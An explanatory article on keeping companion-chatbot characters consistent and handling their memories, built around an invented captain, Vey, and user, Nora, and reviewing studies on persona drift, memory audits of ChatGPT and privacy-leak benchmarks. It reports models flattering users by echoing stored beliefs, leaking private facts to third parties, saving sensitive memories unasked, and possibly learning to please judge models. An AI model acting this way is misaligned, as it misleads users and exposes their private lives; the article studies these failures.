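In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. All groups started with averages between 26 and 28. Without reminders, the average fell to 7.6, so most of the symptoms had disappeared from the conversation.

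| What the model receives | Version for Vey (invented) | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 7.6 |
| Two fixed sentences pointing to the profile | "Remember your character. Continue in a way that reflects it." | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole profile again | "Captain Vey is 71. He guided freighters …" | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction written for the moment | "You have begun to lecture. Use two short sentences, and tell Nora the road is dangerous." | 87% | 18.9 |

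For the two fixed kinds of reminder, the study compared sending them on a set schedule with sending them only when the score had moved past a threshold. The threshold method can react only after the character has changed, and it gave no reliable overall advantage. It also typically sent more reminders, four or five compared with three on the schedule.

The 87% is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the decline after turn 8, when the first reminders could take effect. The students who received tailored instructions lost nearly 8 points in all, and the reported rates imply that they lost about 6 of those before any instruction arrived. Developers should probably remind the model from the start.

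The tailored instructions also had an unfair advantage. The model that wrote them had ratings of the same 18 symptoms that later determined the result, so its instructions could target exactly what the judges were counting. It tried to match the student's behavior in the first four turns rather than the profile, so it would have preserved any early mistake. The study also did not check whether the conversations still sounded natural, and constant instructions to use sea terms might make Vey unbearable.

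Scores held nearly steady over stretches that contained a reminder and fell by about 5 points over stretches without one, which is consistent with the profile's influence fading. But repeating the entire profile slowed the decline by only about a third, so the model apparently also needs help turning a general description into behavior that suits the moment.

### Giving the right trait more weight

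Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, try to supply that help while the model is choosing its words. Their method, Persona Dynamic Decoding, first has the model draft a reply with the full profile. Software then removes one trait at a time and calculates how likely the same draft would have been without it:

> importance of a trait = log (probability of the draft with the full profile ÷ probability without that trait)

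Suppose Vey's draft tells Nora to stay off the foggy road, and removing the trait "blunt about danger" makes that draft 20 times less likely. The trait's importance is then log 20, or about 3. A trait whose removal makes no difference, such as "embarrassed by praise", has an importance of log 1, which is 0. These numbers are invented. As the model writes the actual reply, the software compares the model's predictions at each token with and without the two most important traits, and raises the probability of words that those traits make more likely.

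The method depends on the draft, which can be a problem. If Vey's draft is "Follow your heart", his bluntness contributed nothing to it and will score low, even though Nora needs bluntness at that moment. Liu and colleagues found that deliberately poor drafts left most of the top five traits unchanged, but a clumsy draft is a different problem from one that ignores the decisive trait.

The improvement was modest. With Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o preferred the method's replies in 48.7% of comparisons on a set of Chinese role-playing dialogues, and preferred replies from an ordinary detailed profile in 38.5%. A separate scoring model rated the two almost equally, with averages of 2.85 and 2.83. LLaMA-3-8B gained more, rising from 2.62 to 2.81. These tests scored individual replies, so they cannot show whether a character would stay consistent for longer.

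Developers can also train the model itself to play characters better. Training usually rewards each reply with a single total score, which can hide a failure. A long list of sailing facts might earn Vey full marks for knowledge even though he never talks in lists. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three replies that score (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on three criteria. All three total 2, so ordinary training rewards them equally, including the one that failed the first criterion.

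Multi-Objective Alignment is a training method that scores replies separately on conversation, knowledge of the character and style. At each training step, it concentrates on the criterion whose average score is furthest above its recent trend. It then ignores replies whose total score conflicts with their score on that criterion.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 4.75 out of 5 on PersonaGym, a role-playing test, close to GPT-4o's 4.85. On another test, RoleMRC, it scored 0.75 against GPT-4o's 0.62. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 4.34 on PersonaGym, and most of the improvement came from having the model write out its thoughts in character before replying and mixing in examples from a stronger model. These changes raised the score to 4.70, and training on multiple objectives added the last 0.05. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores as the training reward and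 model judges to evaluate the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what model judges score highly, as seems to have happened in *DynSess*.

### Organizing what the character knows

A profile can also be rearranged so that the model finds the relevant part more easily. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from the theater director Konstantin Stanislavski, who taught actors to draw on remembered experience that fits the scene. The paper divides role-playing into four abilities, shown here with invented examples.

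| Ability | What Vey has to do |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Act on his own profile, not on a stock idea of sailors |
| Recalling | Notice that fog and a frightened driver call for his bluntness |
| Bounding | Admit that he knows little about medicine |
| Enacting | Put all this into two dry sentences that sound like him |

Their prompt, MRPrompt, replaces an unstructured description with a summary, core traits and a set of typical situations, each with its cues, behavior and limits. It also tells the model to work through the four abilities. Vey's profile might gain an entry for "someone plans a dangerous journey", in which he warns them first and sympathizes afterwards.

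This format helped small models most. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 7.11 to 7.61 and Qwen3-8B from 7.95 to 8.12. Scores barely changed for the much larger Qwen3-Max (8.08 to 8.07) and for GLM-4.7 (8.11 to 8.13). Strong models apparently do nearly as well with a plain description. Wang and colleagues tested one reply at a time, so they did not measure whether the format prevents drift in a long conversation.

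A stricter approach is to limit what a character may know. A model that has read all of Sherlock Holmes can let Inspector Lestrade confirm a deduction Holmes made when Lestrade was not there. *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this factual overreach. Its system, ReverieMem, gives each character first-person memories of the scenes they attended. A second store holds facts tagged with the characters who could know them, and a character can retrieve only the facts tagged for them. A third store holds examples of how the character speaks and behaves in different situations, so that they do not always use the same voice.

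The test used 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. Some were about facts the character could know, while for others the correct response was to decline to answer.

| System | Correct when the character could know | Correct refusals | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookWorld, the best earlier system | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without the limit on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
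| ReverieMem with randomly assigned tags | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

The last two rows show that the tags matter and must be accurate. The comparison with BookWorld is less fair because judgments about who could know each fact determined both what ReverieMem could retrieve and which questions called for a refusal. The other systems had no such tags. A companion app would have to work out who knows what from live conversation, whereas Tang and colleagues could check the tags against a finished book.

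The remedies differ greatly in what they cost and in who can use them.

| Remedy | Access to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Its internal activations | Finding the direction for each model, then a small calculation at each capped layer |
| Repeating the profile | Ordinary input | The profile's tokens again each time |
| Instructions for the moment | Ordinary input | Another model to write them, plus the ratings it relies on |
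| Persona Dynamic Decoding | Probabilities of possible next words | Three predictions per token instead of one, with two traits |
| Multi-Objective Alignment | Its weights, for training | 20,000 examples for reinforcement learning after about 310,000 for earlier training, plus a judge's scores |
| MRPrompt | Ordinary input | Rewriting the profile, and a longer input |
| ReverieMem | Ordinary input | Building and checking the stores; 7.4% more tokens and 11.6% more time per reply than a single-pass version |

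A small company that rents a closed model for Vey can generally use only remedies that work through ordinary input. It could start by repeating his short profile near the end of every input, which costs little, and add a few typical situations if the model is small. Tailored instructions are also worth trying if people check that he still sounds natural.

### Whose sister is Beth?

None of this helps if the app loses track of whom a fact belongs to. Suppose the app shortens two of its memory entries to save space and lists both under "Memories". This example is invented:

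> Sister Beth drinking again.
> Gave up rum after putting a ferry aground.

Nora writes that Beth has rung. The software retrieves both notes because both concern drinking, and Vey answers, "My sister Beth never could leave it alone either." The second note is about Vey, but nothing in the input shows that the first is about someone else. If the app saves his reply as a new entry, "Captain Vey has a sister called Beth", later replies will keep repeating the error.

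Tags for who may know a fact would not prevent this, because Nora told Vey about Beth and he is entitled to know. The short note no longer records whose sister Beth is. Tang and colleagues store each fact with a subject, a relation and an object, and an entry such as (Beth, is the sister of, Nora) would preserve that information. A companion app needs to record both who may know a fact and whom it concerns, and the safest arrangement is to keep three separate stores.

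| Store | Invented example | Who can change it | How Vey speaks of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the character | His daughter Ines calls on Sundays | The character's author | "My daughter" |
| Facts about the user | Beth is Nora's sister | Nora | "Your sister" |
| History of the relationship | They end each evening with the time of high tide | Nora and Vey, by what they do together | "Our tide table" |

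The third column is the strongest reason for the separation. The app should update its facts about Nora's life when she says that Beth has stopped drinking, but it should leave Vey's profile unchanged when she teases him that he never had a daughter. A single store with one update rule will get one of these wrong. The app should keep improvised details such as the rum with the facts about Vey, but only after checking them against his profile. It should store the history of the relationship separately because that history involves both of them. If Nora starts again with a different character, that character should not remember evenings spent with Vey.

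Storing facts about the character and the user in separate databases is not enough by itself, because the model receives them all as one text. That text has to label the facts, with headings such as "About you, Captain Vey" and "About Nora", and with full sentences that name the person each fact is about.

None of the studies discussed here measures how often a character claims a user's facts as its own. ReverieMem's questions are about characters in novels, and the boundary tests in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* cover matters outside a character's knowledge, such as later events in the plot. The closest case, from Taheri and colleagues' interviews, is a general assistant that confused a participant with a client, but both were real people. The argument for separate stores therefore rests on how these systems work rather than on a known error rate. A developer could measure the rate fairly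 easily by giving Vey facts about a few hundred invented users, asking him in each conversation whether he has a sister, and counting how often he says yes.

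## Recording what the user says

Keeping Vey's facts separate from Nora's helps only if they are recorded correctly. Software has to pick out what is worth keeping from a conversation, write it as a sentence, and reconcile that sentence with older ones. Nora sees none of this, and a reply based on a wrong entry can sound just as warm as one based on a correct entry.

### One message, five steps

Suppose Nora types the following on a Wednesday. The message and everything the app makes of it are invented.

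> Beth hasn't had a drink in nine days. I'm driving up to see her on Saturday. I told him it's for work.

The first step is extraction. A model reads the message along with a few earlier ones and writes short statements that make sense on their own, so it has to work out that "him" means Nora's husband. It also has to decide what to leave out. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a paper that sets out a general framework for such systems, describes the trade-off. A system that records too freely collects trivia and mistakes, while one that records too little lacks evidence it will need later, and no later step can reliably recover what extraction missed. Nora's three sentences might produce four statements:

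- Beth has not had a drink for nine days.
- Nora will visit Beth on Saturday.
- Nora told her husband that the trip is for work.
- Nora hides things from her husband.

The first three paraphrase Nora. The fourth is a judgment about her character, and its only basis is one lie.

Next, the software compares each statement with the existing entries. It converts the statement into a vector, as in the drift test, and looks for stored vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The statement about Beth's nine days would match entry 1, that she has started drinking again. The lie about work would match entry 2, that Nora is thinking of leaving her husband. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a design in which the software stores every new memory with topic tags, the time, and links to the five most similar older memories,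 which it updates at the same time.

A match shows only that two statements concern the same subject, so in the third step the system has to decide how to handle the difference. The old entry may have been wrong, the situation may have changed, or both statements may be true in different circumstances. Here the situation has changed. If the app overwrites entry 1, Vey has no record of the relapse and can't tell why nine days matter. If it adds the new statement and leaves entry 1 alone, he may receive either one. ChatGPT's older memory system could likewise hold both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", according to an OpenAI FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026).

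The fourth step, consolidation, often runs while the user is away. It merges, shortens and updates related entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a note about a trip to Singapore planned for July. Once the date has passed, the system changes the note to record that the user went. The new note is accurate if the user did go, but if Nora's car had broken down on Saturday, the same rule would store a visit that never happened.

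Merging carries a similar risk. The app could combine the lie about work with entry 2 and store "Nora's marriage is failing and she deceives her husband", which is harsher than anything she typed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that when a model repeatedly rewrites memories, they become more useful at first and then less useful. It recommends linking each summary to the original episodes so that the system can trace and correct a bad generalization.

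By Sunday, a careful app would have these entries:

| Entry | Stored statement | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora's sister Beth has started drinking again. | Nora said it | Out of date, kept as history |
| 6 | On Wednesday, Beth had not had a drink for nine days. | Nora said it | Current |
| 7 | Nora planned to visit Beth on Saturday. | Nora said it | Past, outcome unknown |
| 8 | Nora told her husband that the trip was for work. | Nora said it, if "him" means her husband | Current |
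| 9 | Nora hides things from her husband. | The model concluded it from entry 8 | Unconfirmed |

The last step is retrieval. On Monday Nora writes, "He asked how the conference went." The app has to choose which entries to send to the model with this message. Systems usually start with how similar each entry is to the message, and many combine that with how recent the entry is and how important it seems. In this invented example, the app scores each of the three from 0 to 1 and adds the scores.

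| Entry | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. The trip was "for work" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 6. Beth's nine days | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2. Thinking of leaving her husband | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 5. The time of high tide | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

If there is room for two entries, ranking by similarity alone selects entries 8 and 2, and Vey may bring up the marriage. Ranking by the total selects entries 8 and 6, and he may ask after Beth instead. But Westhäußer and colleagues' system also retrieves the memories linked to a match, so entry 2 could still come back through its link to entry 8.

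### What the user said and what the system concluded

Some systems would never store entry 9. In *A Life of Its Own* (November 2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen compared how open-source projects handle such choices. They selected twelve of 93 eligible projects: four companions, four assistants, one that its makers present as both, and three add-on components. They read the code, the instructions to the model and the documentation, and recorded how each project handles memory, identity, unprompted contact, background activity and actions outside the conversation. They did not run the software, so the study shows what each project's developers set it up to do, but not how often it does so.

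The companions more often stored conclusions about the user and the relationship. Miru, a companion app, keeps the model's impressions of the user, including emotional triggers and habits, and a separate account of how the relationship has developed. Another companion, Psycheros, instructs a model to select memories for their emotional tone and their importance to the relationship. The assistant GAIA, by contrast, accepts only the user's own statements, not the assistant's, as evidence about the user.

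GAIA's rule prevents the app from storing a character's remarks as facts about the user. Suppose Vey draws on entry 9 and tells Nora, "You never were one to tell him things." An app that extracts statements from the whole conversation may store his remark as a new fact about her, and the two entries would then seem to support each other. GAIA would ignore the remark because Nora didn't make it. The rule helps less with the original mistake in entry 9, because the model drew that conclusion from Nora's own words. The rule is also only an instruction in a prompt, so it works only if the model follows it.

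The two groups overlap somewhat. N.E.K.O, a companion, records users' corrections and, in one of its processing modes, skips stretches of conversation in which the user said nothing. Sentient, an assistant, stores facts about health and relationships. Each group contains only four hand-picked systems, so "more often" applies to this sample and can't support an estimate for companion apps in general. Feng and colleagues could not inspect commercial products such as Replika.

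Some companions also rewrite their memories of themselves. The companion pulse keeps separate records about itself, the user and their relationship. It prompts the model to revise any record that hasn't changed for 30 days, and after 90 days it puts more emphasis on growth. This may suit a character who is supposed to develop, but the same schedule would make Vey's profile drift.

Even an ordinary form can lead a model to record conclusions about the user. Westhäußer and colleagues' user profile starts as a set of empty categories that a model fills in during the conversation. One category is personality traits, which users rarely describe explicitly, so a designer who includes it should expect entries like number 9.

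### The entries ChatGPT saved

Real memory entries are hard to obtain because they are in private accounts. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (February 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues recruited 80 ChatGPT users through the research platform Prolific. European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of their data, and these users requested theirs and donated them. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The exported files mark each time ChatGPT updated its memory, and the researchers found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 users.

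| Finding | Share of entries | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| No detected request from the user | 96% | Search for words such as "remember" and "save" |
| Personal data | 28% | Labels by GPT-4o |
| Psychological content | 52% | Labels by GPT-4o |
| Grounded in what the user wrote | 84% | Overlap of words |

The first figure depends on a keyword search. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. This search would miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm a vegetarian". The terms the paper lists are also all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The search can also count messages that aren't requests, such as a question about which store sells paint. Even if it had missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still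 have created about 80% of the entries without being asked.

The labels for personal data are weaker evidence. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, while the model's labels matched theirs 74% of the time on average. If 28% is the true share, labeling every entry "no personal data" would be right 72% of the time, so 74% agreement does little to support the exact figure. The labeling prompt also defined personal data more narrowly than the GDPR does. It treated facts that do not identify anyone, such as a language preference, as non-personal. Under the GDPR, any information about an identifiable person is personal data, which would cover most entries in a named account.

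According to the same labels, 7% of entries (about 140) contained data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health. OpenAI has stated that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. But the search found only 84 requests to save anything, so unless the labels or the search are far off, ChatGPT saved dozens of these entries without being asked.

The psychological labels are more reliable, since the model's labels matched people's 93% of the time, but the category is broad, covering any mention of a mental state. Of its entries, 73% recorded a desire, including ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. One of these recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Nora's entry 3 is almost the same, except that her app inferred it from the times of her chats.

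The 84% is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, not the share of entries that were accurate. That history includes earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT wrote. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. An entry can also reuse words from the history but mean something different. In the invented example, "Nora's husband has started drinking again" would score 100% because every word of it appears in entries 1 and 2.

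In a second, more informative test in the same study, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. Its ratings matched the researchers' own about 94% of the time on a sample of 50. It classed 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred too much. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded that he liked Nirvana. Overall, as many as 23% of ChatGPT's entries may have added something to what people had written.

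### Rewording a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, to keep sensitive facts out of ChatGPT's memory. It predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message, warns the user if that information is sensitive, and suggests a more general wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting cannabis.

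The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the reworded message less revealing than the original in 94% of cases with one version of the tool and in all cases with another. Two of the researchers checked the results and mostly agreed. They also judged the answers to be as useful as before for 87% of the rewordings with the first version and 91% with the second.

These results are promising for factual questions, but the test measured only which of two messages revealed less. The researchers didn't send the reworded messages to a ChatGPT account with memory on to see what it would save. The sample also favored the tool, because they chose messages that made sense without the preceding conversation.

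The tool would be a poor fit for Nora. It might turn "Beth has relapsed and I can't sleep" into "How can people support a relative who has relapsed?" That would protect both sisters' privacy, and Vey could still give a decent answer. But Nora talks to Vey because he knows her, and a general question would give him nothing about her to remember.

### A second audit in four other countries

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) examined 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT made 95.36% of the updates without a direct request, almost exactly the share that Dash and colleagues found.

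The samples are separate, since the second group came through a different recruitment service, Clickworker, and at most five of Dash and colleagues' 80 participants can have lived in any of the four countries. But the methods overlap, because both studies used the same marker in ChatGPT's export files and searched for similar keywords. Zaman and Hoque added Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings, yet the share of requests rose only from 4.1% to 4.6%. This suggests that language and typing errors did not distort the first result much. Both searches would still miss requests in unusual words. The audits show that ChatGPT's saved memory worked this way for very different groups of users, but neither covered other products.

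Zaman and Hoque's figures on health are less consistent. Their labeling model, Llama 3.3 70B, found health information in 2,899 entries (41%), but it gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which the researchers reserved for entries without personal health data. Only 1,291 entries scored higher, so at least 1,608 received contradictory labels, probably because most of the 2,899 were in a category for details such as age, gender and occupation. The 18% of entries that scored higher is a safer estimate, though even that includes diet and exercise.

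Another problem is that the labeling instructions required the model to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user explicitly asked on someone else's behalf. If Nora had typed only "nine days without a drink, shaking every morning", the audit would have counted Beth's symptoms as Nora's.

Zaman and Hoque also conclude that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, and their examples include entries about a persistent cough and treatment for opioid addiction. Such entries are troubling because a person who asked about a cough in March may not have one in June. But the study's counts do not show that ChatGPT favored such information when saving memories. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in memory. Stigmatized conditions, such as mental illness and addiction, made up 8% and 5%, respectively.

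Both audits describe a system that is no longer ChatGPT's default. OpenAI wrote in June that saved memories had relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. In the audits, fewer than one entry in twenty followed such an instruction, so ChatGPT must have treated many other things as cues. The new system depends on instructions even less, because a background process draws on many past conversations at once.

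In OpenAI's own tests, the new system was better at keeping up with changes, with accuracy over time rising from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026). Outsiders will find the new system harder to check, because users now see a summary by default instead of a list of entries and, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the export files no longer contain the entries that made both audits possible.

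### What "forget" can mean

Suppose Nora decides to stay with her husband and tells Vey, "Forget what I said about leaving him." Vey may answer "Forgotten" in each case below, but what happens to entry 2 differs.

| Meaning | What happens to entry 2 (invented) | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | It stays in the store next to a newer entry that she is staying | pulse and GAIA keep outdated facts |
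| Hide | It stays, and Vey mentions it less often | ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" |
| Fade | Its score falls over time until the software moves it to an archive | Ombre Brain, a memory component |
| Delete later | The app hides it now and erases it after a set period | Leon, an assistant |
| Delete | The entry goes, but Nora's original message may remain | ChatGPT's saved memories |

Replacing an entry suits a fact that is no longer true, such as Beth's relapse, while hiding one suits a subject that Nora would rather not discuss tonight. Neither helps if she worries that her husband might one day read the record, because both leave the original sentence in it.

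Fading most closely resembles human forgetting, and it can go wrong in similar ways. Ombre Brain scores each memory for importance and emotion, and a memory fades unless it is important, emotionally intense or often recalled. The name of Beth's doctor might disappear while the night Nora talked about leaving her husband stays, even though Nora would choose the opposite. Feng and colleagues point out that what the companion remembers is then determined by a formula rather than by the user.

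Deleting information also requires deleting every copy of it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, removing a saved memory leaves the original chat in place, and deleting the chat does not necessarily remove the memory. A user has to delete both, along with any other source that contains the information. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Switching memory off isn't enough either, because ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats if the user switches it on again.

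Conclusions are the hardest to remove. Suppose Nora's app has merged entry 2 into a summary that her marriage is failing. Deleting entry 2 doesn't change the summary, so Vey may still treat her as a woman about to leave. The app can find the summary only if it recorded which entries the summary came from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that existing systems often don't record this.

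## Testing whether a character reveals facts where they do not belong

As long as entry 2 is stored anywhere in the app, Vey can reveal it to the wrong person. Suppose Nora asks him to help her write to her landlord about a broken heater. A good letter mentions the heater and the cold bedroom and leaves out her marriage and Beth's drinking. To test for leaks, a developer needs a store of facts, a task, a recipient, and a decision about which facts belong in the reply. The test must also check that the necessary facts appear, because otherwise a character who reveals nothing would get a perfect score.

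### Letters to landlords, doctors and banks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built at Meta and based on contextual integrity. It uses ten software-generated people, each with about 147 attributes, such as an income, a diagnosis or the case number of a divorce. Each person also has about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or describing symptoms to emergency-room staff. On average, a task requires about 7 of the attributes, while 84 are inappropriate to share. The tested model receives all of a person's memories at once and must write a complete message to the recipient. A judge model then lists the attributes that each message reveals.

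The results consist of two measures. Let R(*y*, *a*) be 1 if message *y* reveals attribute *a*, and 0 if it doesn't.

> Violation@*n* = average over attributes *a* of the maximum of R(*y*, *a*), taken over every task where *a* is inappropriate and all *n* messages written for each task
>
> Completeness = average over tasks of the average of R(*y*, *a*), taken over the attributes *a* that the task requires

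Violation@*n* is the share of a person's attributes that the model reveals at least once where they don't belong, counting only attributes that are inappropriate for at least one task. Completeness is the average share of the necessary attributes that reach the recipient.

Because the score uses the maximum, leaking a fact once counts as much as leaking it a hundred times. Suppose Nora has four private facts, and Vey writes five drafts of a letter to her landlord and five of a letter to her employer. If the only leak is a mention of Beth's drinking in one draft, Violation@5 is 1 in 4, or 25%. But Vey leaked only once in 40 chances (four facts in each of ten drafts), a rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's real score was almost the same as the score in this invented example.

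| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5 wrote roughly 230 messages for each person, and a quarter of the attributes leaked at least once across those messages. This is very different from a quarter of the messages containing a leak. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out the most information that the recipient needed.

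The models often chose the right area of life but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it didn't need. Messages by GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B also included facts from unrelated areas of life, such as the applicant's weight loss in a loan application and a withheld bonus in an account of symptoms for an emergency room.

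Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the table describes 2025. The best evidence on products in use in mid-2026 is *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026). The researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and gave them 83 attributes for each of two invented people. In their tests, only Gemini would send an email by itself. It revealed the targeted attribute to the recipient in 31.9% of attempts, although nobody had mentioned that attribute in the current conversation. Across all attempts, it revealed 71% of the attributes at least once, including immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. The researchers were trying to extract these facts, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary request would reveal them.

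The audit also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on asking a character direct questions. Replika did not reveal certain health details when Jarin and colleagues asked for them directly, but it revealed them every time a task called for them. Revealing them to the account's owner is not in itself a leak, but Vey would leak Nora's details if her husband picked up her phone and asked for help with such a task.

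### Small chances over many evenings

GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the attributes inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one message per task. Five messages per task brought the total to 25.1%. A simple formula shows why leaks accumulate:

> chance of at least one leak in *n* replies = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is the chance that a single reply leaks a particular fact, the chance that none of *n* replies leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose Vey has a 2% chance of leaking Beth's relapse in each reply that someone else can see. Over 50 such replies, the chance that he never leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%.

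A tester can use the same arithmetic to judge how much a clean result shows. If Vey leaks in 2% of replies, a test of 50 replies has a 36% chance of containing no leak. The test needs 149 replies to bring that chance below 5%.

The formula assumes that the replies are independent and that *p* stays the same, but GPT-5's results don't fit it. At 0.1% each, 40 tasks could reveal at most 4% of the attributes, even if no two tasks leaked the same one. They revealed 9.6%, so the later tasks must have leaked more on average than the first. Repeating the tasks, however, revealed less than the formula predicts. If every attribute had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each round of 40 tasks, five rounds would have revealed 1 − 0.904^5, or about 40%. The actual figure was 25.1%, which suggests that some attributes leaked repeatedly while others rarely did.

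Replies within one conversation are even less independent, because each becomes part of the input for the next. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned the *CIMemories* tasks into conversations between two models, one of which played the landlord or psychiatrist. Leakage was up to three times as high in six-turn conversations as in one-turn conversations. If each turn offers one new chance to leak, the formula predicts nearly six times as much for a small *p*. The models in this comparison had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact ratio may not hold for larger ones.

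For Vey, *p* also depends on the conversation. It is close to zero when Nora asks about tides and the app retrieves nothing about Beth, but it may be high when she asks for help with a letter to Beth's employer. A tester will therefore learn more from fifty different situations than from fifty repetitions of the same one.

### When the user is the only reader

Most of Vey's replies go to Nora alone. A fact can still be out of place there, as when she asks for a soup recipe and gets a remark about her marriage. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a question and an average of ten memories:

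- In 200 cases, the question needed none of the memories from other areas of the user's life, and a judge looked for such memories in the reply.
- In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, but the memories contained a belief or self-image that might bias it.
- In the remaining 100, a good answer depended on a memory.

The judge scored leaks and biased agreement from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure. Each model gave three replies to each of these cases and failed the case if any reply failed. On the 100 helpful cases, each model gave one reply and failed if it missed a relevant memory.

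| Model | Leak from another area of life | Agreement caused by memory | Helpful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The rule about three replies makes the failure rates look worse. A model that fails 53% of cases fails in between 18% and 53% of individual replies. The cases were also difficult by design. A search program kept changing the memories and questions to make three models fail, and the researchers then tried the best candidates on other models, so the median doesn't estimate how often leaks occur in everyday conversation. Comparing models is still informative, since GPT-5.2 leaked in 4% of the cases and another model leaked in 91% of the same cases. When the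 researchers swapped memories between cases at random, failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12, so the combination of memory and question matters.

In one common type of leak, the model applied the user's circumstances to someone else in a similar position, with an average failure rate of 45%. Suppose Nora asks how a friend should tell her husband about a job abroad, and Vey answers as if the friend, like Nora, were thinking of leaving her husband. The reply would hurt nobody if only Nora read it, but she might forward it.

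The judge's standard is strict for a companion. *Memadapter* (2026) reproduces the rule that a memory belongs in a reply only if it is necessary, makes the answer materially better, or comes from an area the user asked about. If Nora asks for the time of high tide and Vey adds "How is Beth?", he may lose points for doing what a friend would do. The disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed had a similar standard for general assistants. They accepted a remembered fact when it was relevant to the current task, and found it more acceptable if the assistant said where it came from. By that standard, "You told me Beth was nine days dry" is better than an unexplained allusion to her drinking.

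The results on agreeing with the user are more worrying for Nora. Suppose the app has stored her belief that drinkers recover only when their families cut them off. She asks for research on helping a relative, and Vey tells her that cutting Beth off is best. Vey has repeated her belief instead of reporting the research, though it has leaked nothing. In *PersistBench*, such failures were most common when a question invited the model to confirm the user's view of herself, at 95% on average, and no type was below 92%. Disabling memory reduced them substantially, which suggests that memory strengthens a tendency the models already have.

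Scores this close to 100% make it hard to compare models. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, reran the benchmark on seven models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average failure rate of 96.5% on agreement. They used the same cases, so any exaggeration in the original figures would carry over to theirs.

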